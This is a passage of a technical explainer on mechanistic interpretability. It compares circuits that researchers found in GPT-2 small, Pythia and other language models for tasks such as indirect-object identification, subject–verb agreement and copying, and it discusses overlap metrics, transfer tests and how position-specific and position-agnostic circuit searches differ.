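- ABBA: When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- BABA: When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to

In these labels, A is the indirect object, B is the subject and the final letter is the answer. Both prompts have the same length and the same answer, "Mary".

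Wang and colleagues described one circuit for both orders, but some of the information it carries has to change with the order. The S-inhibition heads' stronger signal indicates where the repeated name first appeared, and they traced this signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in these earlier heads' outputs from prompts with altered positions caused a drop in the logit difference at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore seem to carry information about where the name first appeared, but very little about which name it was.

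John's first mention is the second name in the ABBA prompt and the first name in the BABA prompt. GPT-2 small could handle the two orders by sending different values along the same paths or by using different paths. A list of the heads and edges used for each prompt would differ only in the second case.

### Tracing a single prompt

A circuit averaged over many prompts can't show which of these happens, so Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the answer to find why each attention head attends where it does.

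Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from token d to token s depends on the residual streams at the two tokens, x_d and x_s, and on a matrix Ω that combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k:

score = x_d · Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Each pair of directions is a channel. A channel with strength 2 adds 3 to the score when the attending token's component along u_k is 1.5 and the other token's component along v_k is 1. If the other token's component is −1 instead, the channel subtracts 3.

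The stream x_d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each channel's contribution splits further into one part per component. A candidate signal is one component's output along one direction. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate adds to the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the strongest candidates one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit. The method does the same for the token that the head attends to, then repeats the process for the heads that produced the signals.

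ACC++ needs no counterfactual prompt, and the IOI circuits it finds in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges. But it explains only attention, so when a signal comes from an MLP block, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the block to produce it.

### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced every prompt that the model answered correctly. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

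J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they have 140 distinct edges in total, and the index is 60/140, or 0.43. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. In this example, each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other, so 0.43 can make the overlap seem smaller than it is.

They then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups by wording. Pythia-160M showed almost the reverse, with many small groups based on wording and little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several groups mixed both name orders and wordings.

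Wording seems to matter little in GPT-2 small, and name order seems to matter little in Pythia-160M. Neither result holds for language models in general on this task, so studying only one of these models could be misleading.

The traces include the token at which each head acts, but the grouping doesn't use token positions. A head that does the same thing three tokens later counts as the same head, so shifted positions alone can't explain the groups.

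Separate groups can still contain very similar circuits. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia-160M circuits for two wordings, one about two people "working at the store" and one about two people "commuting to the station". Most heads had a close match in the other circuit. One difference was that head L4H5 acts on the repeated name in both prompts but also acts on the last token of the "station" prompt, which may help the model tell apart the two occurrences of "to" in that prompt.

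### The same head with different inputs

The split in GPT-2 small is more informative, because Franco and colleagues could trace much of it to one head. They took the most typical circuit from each group and added up the signals arriving at each head. Many heads received nearly the same signals in both circuits, but name-mover head L9H9 received different ones, even though it copies the indirect object to the output in both. At the last token, its summed signals from the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

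The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads add the same feature to "Kelly", which a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head L8H6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes that feature into the final "to". The features at the two positions match, so L9H9 attends to "Kelly" and copies the name. The text that activates the feature most strongly includes pairs that aren't people, such as x and y in code or two numbered variables.

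In the ABBA prompt, the indirect object comes first, so the feature would point to the wrong name. L9H9 instead relies on vaguer signals, with descriptions such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Both circuits also use a feature for proper nouns, which helps L9H9 attend to names.

These findings fit the earlier evidence that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal. If this signal has one value for "attend to the second name" and another for "attend to the first", it could easily point in opposite directions for the two name orders. It might then be better to describe GPT-2 small as having one mechanism with two settings.

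A change in the signal's sign can't be the whole explanation, because the matching signals at the indirect object would also have to change sign to keep L9H9's attention there. Franco and colleagues found a similarity near zero for those signals, so the model seems to mark the second name in a way that it doesn't mark the first.

The evidence is weaker for the descriptions than for the groups. The comparison at L9H9 uses one prompt from each group, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as name order. Language models wrote the descriptions and helped simplify the diagrams, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. In a larger automated test, a model could use the descriptions to tell a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

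They also found shared heads with different signals when they translated the IOI task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components in all four languages, but its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

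Wu and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion from a different task, subject–verb agreement. The model has to give more probability to verbs that match the subject, such as "is" after "The book on the table" and "are" after "The books on the table".

They scored edges with conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a variant of the integrated-gradients method that did well on the *MIB* benchmark. The older method, EAP-IG, multiplies the total change in an activation between the corrupted and the clean prompt by the average gradient over the steps between them. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step and adds up the results:

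EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · average of g_k

CEAP score = Σ_k (a_(k+1) − a_k) · g_k

Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The output doesn't respond to the largest rise, so the activation's real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. CEAP gives this score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67 and gets 1.11, so it would rank this edge above one with a real effect of 1.

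CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's across samples of the same template, but they were not reliably more faithful. Both methods calculate their scores with the whole model running, and the activations change once researchers ablate the edges outside the circuit.

Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Variation between individual prompts can't explain this difference, because circuits for different prompts in the same group still overlapped.

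They report that different templates also activate different circuits in Pythia-160M, and in IOI and greater-than. In greater-than, however, "template" refers to the tens digit of the start year, and all the prompts have the same wording. The differences between those circuits therefore come from the numbers in the prompts, not the phrasing. The circuits mostly changed gradually from one digit to the next instead of forming clear groups.

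### Different edges or the same edges elsewhere?

Wu and colleagues appear to give each edge one score for the whole prompt. They describe a circuit of 6,000 edges in GPT-2 small as about 20% of the total, which fits the model's 32,491 position-agnostic edges. A graph with a copy of each edge at every token would have many more.

Summing over positions makes the low overlap more convincing. If the model used an edge at the second token in one template and at the fifth token in another, the edge would count as shared. Near-zero overlap therefore means the search selected different connections, not the same connections at shifted positions. A high overlap is less informative, because a shared edge might act on the subject in one template and on a preposition in the other. Summing could also hide an edge whose effects cancel out in one template but not in another.

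The templates themselves offer another explanation for the low overlap. In 6 of the 15 pairs of templates, the noun that determines the verb is the last token of the prompt. In the other 9, it comes earlier:

| Prompt | Noun that determines the verb | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The teachers the parent | "parent", the last token | Use the number of the current word |
| The senators like to watch television shows and | "senators", the second token | Carry the number forward to the last token |

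The first prompt looks ungrammatical, but it can continue as "The teachers the parent likes are here". In principle, the model can pick the verb's form there without moving any information about the noun between tokens. In the second prompt, some attention head has to move the grammatical number of "senators" to the end of the prompt. If the two groups of circuits follow this division, the model uses different edges partly because the templates require different work. That would make the difference less surprising, even though a linguist would call both tasks subject–verb agreement.

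### A circuit that fails on another prompt

Researchers also used these two prompts to test what happens when they apply one prompt's circuit to another. The "senators" circuit has 712 edges and the "parent" circuit has 754. They share 164 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.126. This overlap is low, but two random circuits of the same sizes would share only about 17 edges.

For the "parent" prompt, the score is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural ones. The full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072. The circuit from the "senators" prompt scored −0.224, which means it gave plural verbs, the wrong form, a higher probability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the model in the opposite of the intended direction, and warn that steering a model through a circuit could backfire on unfamiliar templates.

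The score of −0.224 may only mean that the borrowed circuit had no effect. In this test, every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. If the circuit did nothing, the model would get that prompt's score, which should be negative, though Wu and colleagues don't report it. A circuit with no effect is still a failure for anyone trying to control a model, but it is less alarming than one with the reverse effect.

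Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well, even though the two circuits shared only 164 edges. On the "senators" prompt, the full model scored 0.353, the prompt's own circuit scored 0.336, and the circuit from the "parent" prompt scored 0.257.

Rai and colleagues found that such one-way transfers are the most common outcome. For each pair of prompt variants, they tested whether one variant's circuit was significantly less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit:

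| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These circuits are position-agnostic, so they can't fail just because the relevant words moved. But any shortfall beyond the estimated noise counts as a failure, so a failure can be small. A one-way transfer may mean that one circuit contains most of what the other needs plus something extra.

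The Jaccard index poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer in either direction.

### Would a sparser model use one circuit?

Wu and colleagues see template-dependent circuits as a weakness of the models. People can apply one agreement rule to any sentence, so the researchers think a model that needs several circuits is storing redundant algorithms. They wondered whether a model with far fewer connections would have to merge these algorithms.

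They tested this on small transformers that other researchers had trained on code with most of the weights set to zero. One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the other was to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. The circuits contained about 5.2% of each model's edges. Two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03.

| Model | Quotation marks | "Else" and "elif" |
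|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model with a similar loss, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse model, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The values are average overlaps between circuits from different templates. The sparse model closest to the dense model in overall performance had no more overlap than the dense model. Among the sparse models, those with fewer weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between the two tasks. They may therefore have been reusing the same few edges for everything, without developing a single algorithm for each task.

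The circuits overlap considerably in all these models. An index of 0.37 means that two circuits of equal size share just over half their edges. These circuits can fairly be called different, but they differ much less than the circuits for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small.

### One agreement circuit for several templates

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the same grammatical task in Pythia-1B and found one small circuit that works across most of their templates. It consists of one attention head, L13H7, and 18 MLP neurons.

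The circuit is position-specific, but its positions are defined by their role in the sentence rather than by a fixed index. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, wherever it appears. They are close to inactive on singular nouns and fire strongly on plural ones. The attention head carries the subject's number to the last token, where the other eight neurons act. Three of these promote the matching verb form and five work against it.

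Yao and colleagues built the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The guard near the doctors", so its score on other templates can't come from separate mechanisms found on those templates. A circuit found on mixed prompts can contain two separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit found on a mixture of addition and box prompts can be faithful on both (0.92 and 0.70), even though a circuit found on either task alone fails on the other.

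The tests use the agreement gap G, which is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Let G_b be the gap on the original sentence, and G_s the gap, for the same two verbs, after changing the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. Then

necessity = (G_b − G after averaging out the circuit) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G after patching the circuit) / (G_b − G_s)

For the original template, G_b is 3.48 and G_s is −3.48. Patching the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other subject brings the gap to −2.30. The sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.30) / 6.96, or 83%, so patching these few activations has most of the effect of changing the subject.

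| Template | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The eyes of the monument | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also works with new words. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subjects and 85% with 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run".

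### Patching between templates

High scores on each template could still hide differences in what the neurons and the head carry, as with L9H9 in IOI. Yao and colleagues therefore patched the circuit's activations from one template into another. For example, they took the activations from "The guards that liked the doctor" and put them into a sentence with a singular subject and a prepositional phrase. These are the sufficiencies for three of the donor templates:

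| Sentence that receives the patch | From prepositional phrase | From subject relative clause | From simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 59% |
| Subject relative clause | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Object relative clause | 72% | 82% | 53% |
| Simple | 85% | 93% | 78% |

Patches between templates worked about as well as patches within one, except with simple donors. This suggests that the rest of the model uses the circuit's activations in much the same way in all these sentences, which is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than a list of shared components would be.

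Simple sentences respond well to activations from other templates, but activations from simple sentences have much less effect on the other templates. The agreement gap was largest on simple sentences, at 6.49, so a weak preference for the right verb can't explain this asymmetry.

A likely explanation is that "guard" is both the subject and the last token. Its number is already available where the model predicts the verb, so L13H7 has less number information to move there. Patching the head's output into a longer sentence would then transfer less of that information. This would also explain why the circuit is least necessary for simple sentences, though Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

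If that is right, their results and those of Wu and colleagues both suggest that attention has to do less work when a template ends with the subject than when other words follow it.

### One extra word

Yao and colleagues also altered the original template in six ways. Adding an opening word such as "Apparently" changes the subject's index but not its distance from the verb, while adding adjectives to the second noun changes only the distance. The circuit's sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% with either change, so the circuit doesn't depend on a fixed index or distance, at least over a few tokens.

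The exception was prompts with an adverb before the verb, such as "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. The patch reduced the agreement gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still slightly preferred the verb that matched the original subject.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last token are specialised for predicting a verb straight after a noun phrase. After "often", the model may use the same neurons at the subject and the same attention head, but different neurons to choose the verb form. They propose keeping the earlier part of the circuit and searching for new neurons at the last token to see whether only the final step changes.

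The cross-template tests also don't show how L13H7 finds the subject when there is another noun nearby. The patch changes the neurons at the subject, the head's output and the neurons at the last token all at once, so the new grammatical number reaches the end of the sentence directly. The researchers also choose which token counts as the subject. Such labels can help a circuit, as S2 Hacking showed in IOI, although here the rest of the model keeps running.

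This is also only part of the model's agreement mechanism. Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand, and they note that a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. By the end of training, L13H7 reads about half as much signal from the preposition as from the subject. "The guard that liked the doctor" has no preposition, so this part of the route must differ between templates even though the head is the same.

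### Shared components with different connections

Whether two templates use "the same circuit" depends partly on how detailed the description is. Suppose both templates use heads A, B and C. In one, A sends information to B, and B sends it to C. In the other, A and B each send information directly to C. The circuits share every component but only one of their three distinct edges, so the Jaccard index is 1 for components and 0.33 for edges. Even a shared edge can carry different signals, as the edges into L9H9 may for the two name orders.

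Franco and colleagues saw this pattern when they grouped the same IOI traces by component, by edge and by individual signal. The templates became easier to separate at each finer level. GPT-2 small has 156 components in this graph, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible combinations of edge and direction, so two circuits can differ in many more ways at the finer levels.

Other studies also find more agreement at the level of components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. On average, the two ways of prompting shared 73% of the attention heads in the class the paper studies, and the shared heads produced the same outputs.

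*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP, which keeps token positions separate, to examine circuits in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, as the models rate sentences or pairs of sentences. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits about as much as using a different half of the data. On one task, for example, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts had an edge overlap of 75%, compared with 65% to 70% for the circuits from two halves of the same data.

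Renaming the labels that introduce each part of the prompt had a larger effect than changing the instructions, reducing the overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, two circuits for the same task overlapped about as little as circuits for different tasks. The overlap between components was still above 45% in every comparison, so rewording doesn't always lead to a different circuit.

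Wu and colleagues also asked a different question about agreement than Yao and colleagues did. They searched for a new circuit on every prompt and compared the most important edges, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether one existing circuit could control the verb in other templates. A circuit can control the verb even if a new search would rank other components higher. In the main tests by Yao and colleagues, the verb always agrees with the first noun, but many of Wu and colleagues' prompts require agreement with the second. GPT-2 small may also have a more fragmented solution than Pythia-1B, which is about eight times as large.

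The Pythia-1B results show that a model can reuse a mechanism on sentence structures that researchers didn't use to find it. That counts against the idea that every template has its own circuit. But a circuit that works on every template tested may still fail on a new one, so Wu and colleagues are right that researchers should test a proposed task circuit on new templates before relying on it to control a model.

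They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts for which a model uses the same circuit. This definition would depend on the model instead of on human categories, but the adverb example shows how hard it would be to apply. If only the last step changes after "often", the two sentences belong to the same task at the subject and to different tasks at the verb.

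## When two circuits look different, are the mechanisms different?

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task by the circuit a model uses, which works only if different circuits contain different mechanisms. But a search may return different edges because the model has several routes to the same answer, and small differences in the data determine which route the search keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests for this by changing the words in a prompt while keeping the task and layout the same.

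### Copying rare and common words

In this task, the model has to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. A shortened version looks like this:

- lamp river coat green stone hat lamp river coat

The answer is "green" because "green" followed "lamp river coat" the first time. The real prompts have 21 tokens: five random words, the target, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and built each prompt from words in a single band. All bands had the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers then used ACDC, which removes an edge if actually patching it barely changes the output. They ran it on three separate datasets per condition for each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million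 to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every condition. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band, so its results are harder to interpret.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
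| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

The overlap columns give the average Jaccard index. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands share only a little more than half their edges, but two circuits from the same band hardly overlap any more than that. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap is statistically reliable in all five models, so the band does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but the effect is small compared with the variation between datasets. Someone with only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily mistake that variation for a difference in how the model handles them.

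### Running a circuit on another condition's prompts

The accuracy columns come from a cross-condition transfer test, which runs the circuit from one condition on the prompts of the others. Average accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. If rare and common words needed different mechanisms, each circuit would have done much worse on the other conditions' prompts than on its own. The paper calls this combination of different edges and interchangeable behaviour "phantom specialization".

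To see which edges matter, the researchers grouped them by how many of the five conditions they were selected in. The edges selected in all five form a core that alone reaches 62% accuracy in Pythia-160M but only 12% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges selected in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between this core and the full circuit in all models above 70 million parameters. Edges unique to one condition therefore add almost nothing. They are also unstable across datasets, with 87% to 93% appearing in only one of the three.

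Another test adds a condition's own edges to the core and compares the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on its own condition

A value near 1 means that the added edges help everywhere. The values range from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The paper describes the added edges as those selected in only one condition. Yet in all five models, the reported gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added back every edge outside the core, including many also selected in other conditions. The test then amounts to running the full circuit on the other conditions' prompts, which the table already covers.

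The averages also hide a larger drop in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% on prompts with common words. Circuits from the two more common bands reach only 71.7% on prompts with rare words, while the rarer bands' own circuits score 80% and 86%. The circuits for the rarest words are larger (3.2% of the model's edges, against 2.5% for the most common words), so the smaller circuits may simply lack routes needed for harder prompts.

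Results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, fit this explanation. Rare words didn't consistently lead to larger circuits there, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The results were otherwise similar to those on the first task. The circuits had different edges, but transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99.

On the copying task, circuits in all five models still have a small advantage on their own condition. The researchers attribute this to their choice of replacement values, because the advantage disappears when they ablate with zeros. But zero ablation reduces the three largest models to almost zero accuracy, which is too low for an advantage to show. With mean ablation, which keeps the circuits working, the advantage in those three models is larger, about 5 to 7 percentage points, though not statistically significant. Some real specialization may therefore remain.

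ACDC's search procedure helps explain why the edges vary so much. Suppose either edge A or edge B is enough to carry a signal to the output. If ACDC tests A first, removing it changes little, so ACDC drops A and has to keep B. On a slightly different dataset, A's effect might just exceed the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and drops B. The two circuits then share neither edge, even though the model has both routes in each case.

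Attribution scores support this explanation. Between 59% and 84% of the edges unique to one condition scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the core edges.

Changing the prompt length gave much the same result in Pythia-160M. Removing the ten unrelated words shortens the prompt to 11 tokens and puts the target 5 tokens back instead of 15. On the short prompts, the circuit from the long prompts scored 88.9% and the circuit from the short prompts scored 82.7%, although the Jaccard index of the two circuits was only 0.54. Both circuits were position-agnostic, so they couldn't fail just because the target had moved.

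### Swapping activations between prompts

Transfer tests only compare outputs, so the researchers also intervened inside the full model. In their interchange test, they copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the same place in another prompt, then checked whether the model output the first prompt's target. In models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

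How much this shows depends on the depth of the swap. The researchers made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models. The prediction is computed directly from that layer's output, so a swap there has to reproduce the first prompt's prediction, however the model arrived at it. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two more layers follow the swap, so the result shows that those layers can use an answer from any band, but not that the earlier layers find the answer in the same way.

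The model does process rare words differently in one respect. Converting the residual stream into a prediction after each layer shows when the prediction settles. In Pythia-1.4B, it settles about 61% of the way through the model for common words and 90% for rare ones. The cause is unknown, but the same delay appears in the extracted circuits.

### A task with two different mechanisms

Finding no difference means little if the tests can't detect one. As a positive control, the researchers created a task with two rules. Each prompt starts with a cue token, followed by six random tokens and then a repeat of one of them. Under one cue, the model must output the token that followed the repeated one earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it must output the repeated token's fixed partner, which it memorised during training.

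They trained ten four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked that the two rules relied on different components. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers reduced accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% and left the memorised rule intact. Ablating the MLP blocks in those layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20%, while copying stayed at 99%. Six of the seven models passed this check.

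In these six models, circuits for different rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. Edges from one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule (transfer efficiency −0.06).

The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms as different as copying with attention heads and recalling a fact with MLP blocks. It would be much harder to distinguish two copying mechanisms that share most of their heads, or to detect the same heads working on different tokens, and the control doesn't cover either case.

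### Keeping an edge or everything a component sends

How similar two circuits look also depends on how much of the model a test leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. Edge-level evaluation replaces what A sends to C with its value from the corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation leaves all of A's outgoing edges intact, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

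The difference is very large for the core of edges common to all five conditions:

| Model | Accuracy of the core, edge level | Accuracy of the core, source level |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia-1B | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, a list of edges that mostly fails by itself looks nearly perfect when the test adds all the other edges from the same components, a gap of 85 percentage points. This source-level evaluation also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits with different edges from the same heads become identical once the test includes all of those heads' edges.

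Position-agnostic evaluation is lenient in a similar way, because it keeps each edge at all 21 tokens. Suppose the model needs an edge at one token for rare words and at another for common words. The circuit found for rare words would still work on prompts with common words, and vice versa, because each circuit keeps the edge at both tokens. The researchers acknowledge that transfer may therefore look stronger than it would with position-specific circuits.

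### Does the same edge act at different tokens?

The paper's token-by-token EAP-IG attribution scores roughly indicate how large such differences are. The original and corrupted prompts differ only in the five repeated words at the end, so every score before those words is exactly zero. Between 64% and 74% of the total attribution falls on the last token, where the model makes its prediction, and the share decreases towards the first repeated word. Summing the signed scores over positions would cancel 7% to 13% of the total.

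Patching detects only what differs between the prompts, so earlier tokens may matter despite the zeros. Copying relies partly on previous-token heads, which act at the target, where both prompts are identical. A position-specific search on these prompts would miss that step.

When two circuits shared an edge, its attribution had a similar distribution over the five tokens in both. In Pythia-1.4B, making these distributions match would require moving an average of 3.2% of an edge's attribution to other tokens for circuits from the same band, and 4.7% for circuits from different bands. The differences were similarly small in the other models, but statistically reliable in all five.

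The researchers don't call this specialization, because they didn't test whether a position-specific circuit that works on one band fails on another. Their comparison also can't fully distinguish a change in where an edge acts from a change in which edges matter.

### How much do circuits change with the data?

Much of the variation in the copying circuits came from using a new dataset, and the same is true of other methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied position-agnostic EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap samples, which they created by drawing prompts at random from one dataset and allowing repeats. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices for two of the tasks:

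| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

In every row of this table, resampling the original prompts changes the circuits more than paraphrasing does. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the effect of paraphrasing on circuits dramatic, and they attribute it to differences between templates.

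That is odd, because paraphrased prompts should differ from the original dataset at least as much as a random sample of it does. The experiments may not be fully comparable. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but only 15% or 16% in the other two. Resampling the same prompts shouldn't quadruple the error, so something else probably changed, such as the size of the datasets or circuits.

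Some of the circuits were also very small. When Méloux and colleagues compared seven search settings for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, five of the resulting circuits had between 5 and 11 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share all but two of their edges have a Jaccard index of only 5/9, or 0.56.

Part of the instability comes from the model, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. With real patches in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With EAP scores, it was often larger than the average, so the gradient estimates also add noise.

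Circuits found for the same task can all draw on a small set of edges, yet few of those edges appear consistently. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, but 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### Do positions make a circuit more stable?

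Splitting scores by position could make a circuit more stable or less stable, depending on how an edge's effect is spread over the prompt. Suppose the average score at each token varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors at different tokens are independent:

| Edge | True scores | Sum over positions | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 at one token, −9 at another | 1 ± 1.4 | 10 ± 1 and −9 ± 1 |
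| Y | 1 at each of 12 tokens | 12 ± 3.5 | 1 ± 1 at each token |

The positive and negative scores of edge X nearly cancel, so their sum is smaller than the random error. A position-agnostic search might include the edge on one dataset and miss it on another, while a position-specific search would reliably find it at both tokens.

Edge Y, by contrast, has a sum clearly above zero, but its score at any one token is no larger than the error, so a position-specific search would pick different tokens each time it ran. Adding up T equal scores multiplies the signal by T but the error by only √T if the errors are independent. The benefit is smaller if errors at different tokens are positively correlated, as they might be when they come from the same prompts.

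A position-specific search also has more chances to select an edge by accident. On greater-than prompts, it ranks 423,588 edges instead of 32,491. If one in 10,000 unimportant edges scored high enough by chance, the position-specific circuit would contain about 42 of them, compared with about 3 in the position-agnostic one.

Two runs can even agree on every edge without agreeing on a single position. Suppose edges A and B each matter about equally at two neighbouring tokens, and a position-specific circuit has room for two entries:

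| | A at token 5 | A at token 6 | B at token 8 | B at token 9 | Position-specific circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 | A at 5, B at 8 |
| Run 2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | A at 6, B at 9 |

Both edges have a total score of 10 in both runs, so a position-agnostic search would select A and B each time, and the two resulting circuits would have a Jaccard index of 1. The position-specific circuits have an index of 0, even though no score changed by more than 0.4.

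*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides some evidence that positions are stable in practice. When two circuits from the same band shared an edge, its attribution was distributed over tokens in nearly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. A search could still select different positions, as with edge A in the two runs above, where the scores have a cosine similarity of 0.997. Such near-ties between positions are probably less common in the copying task, where about two thirds of the attribution falls on one token.

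*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* provides a more direct measurement, an overlap of 65% to 70% between PEAP circuits from two halves of the same data. Determining whether positions raised or lowered that figure would require comparing it with the overlap between position-agnostic circuits from the same halves.

When two position-specific circuits have low overlap, a transfer test is still needed to check whether their mechanisms differ. In the example with edges A and B, one could run the first circuit on the second run's prompts, keeping A only at token 5 and B only at token 8. If it worked as well as the second circuit, the choice between neighbouring tokens would make no practical difference. If it failed on prompts with the same layout, the positions would matter.

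## Does a mechanism found in short prompts survive in long ones?

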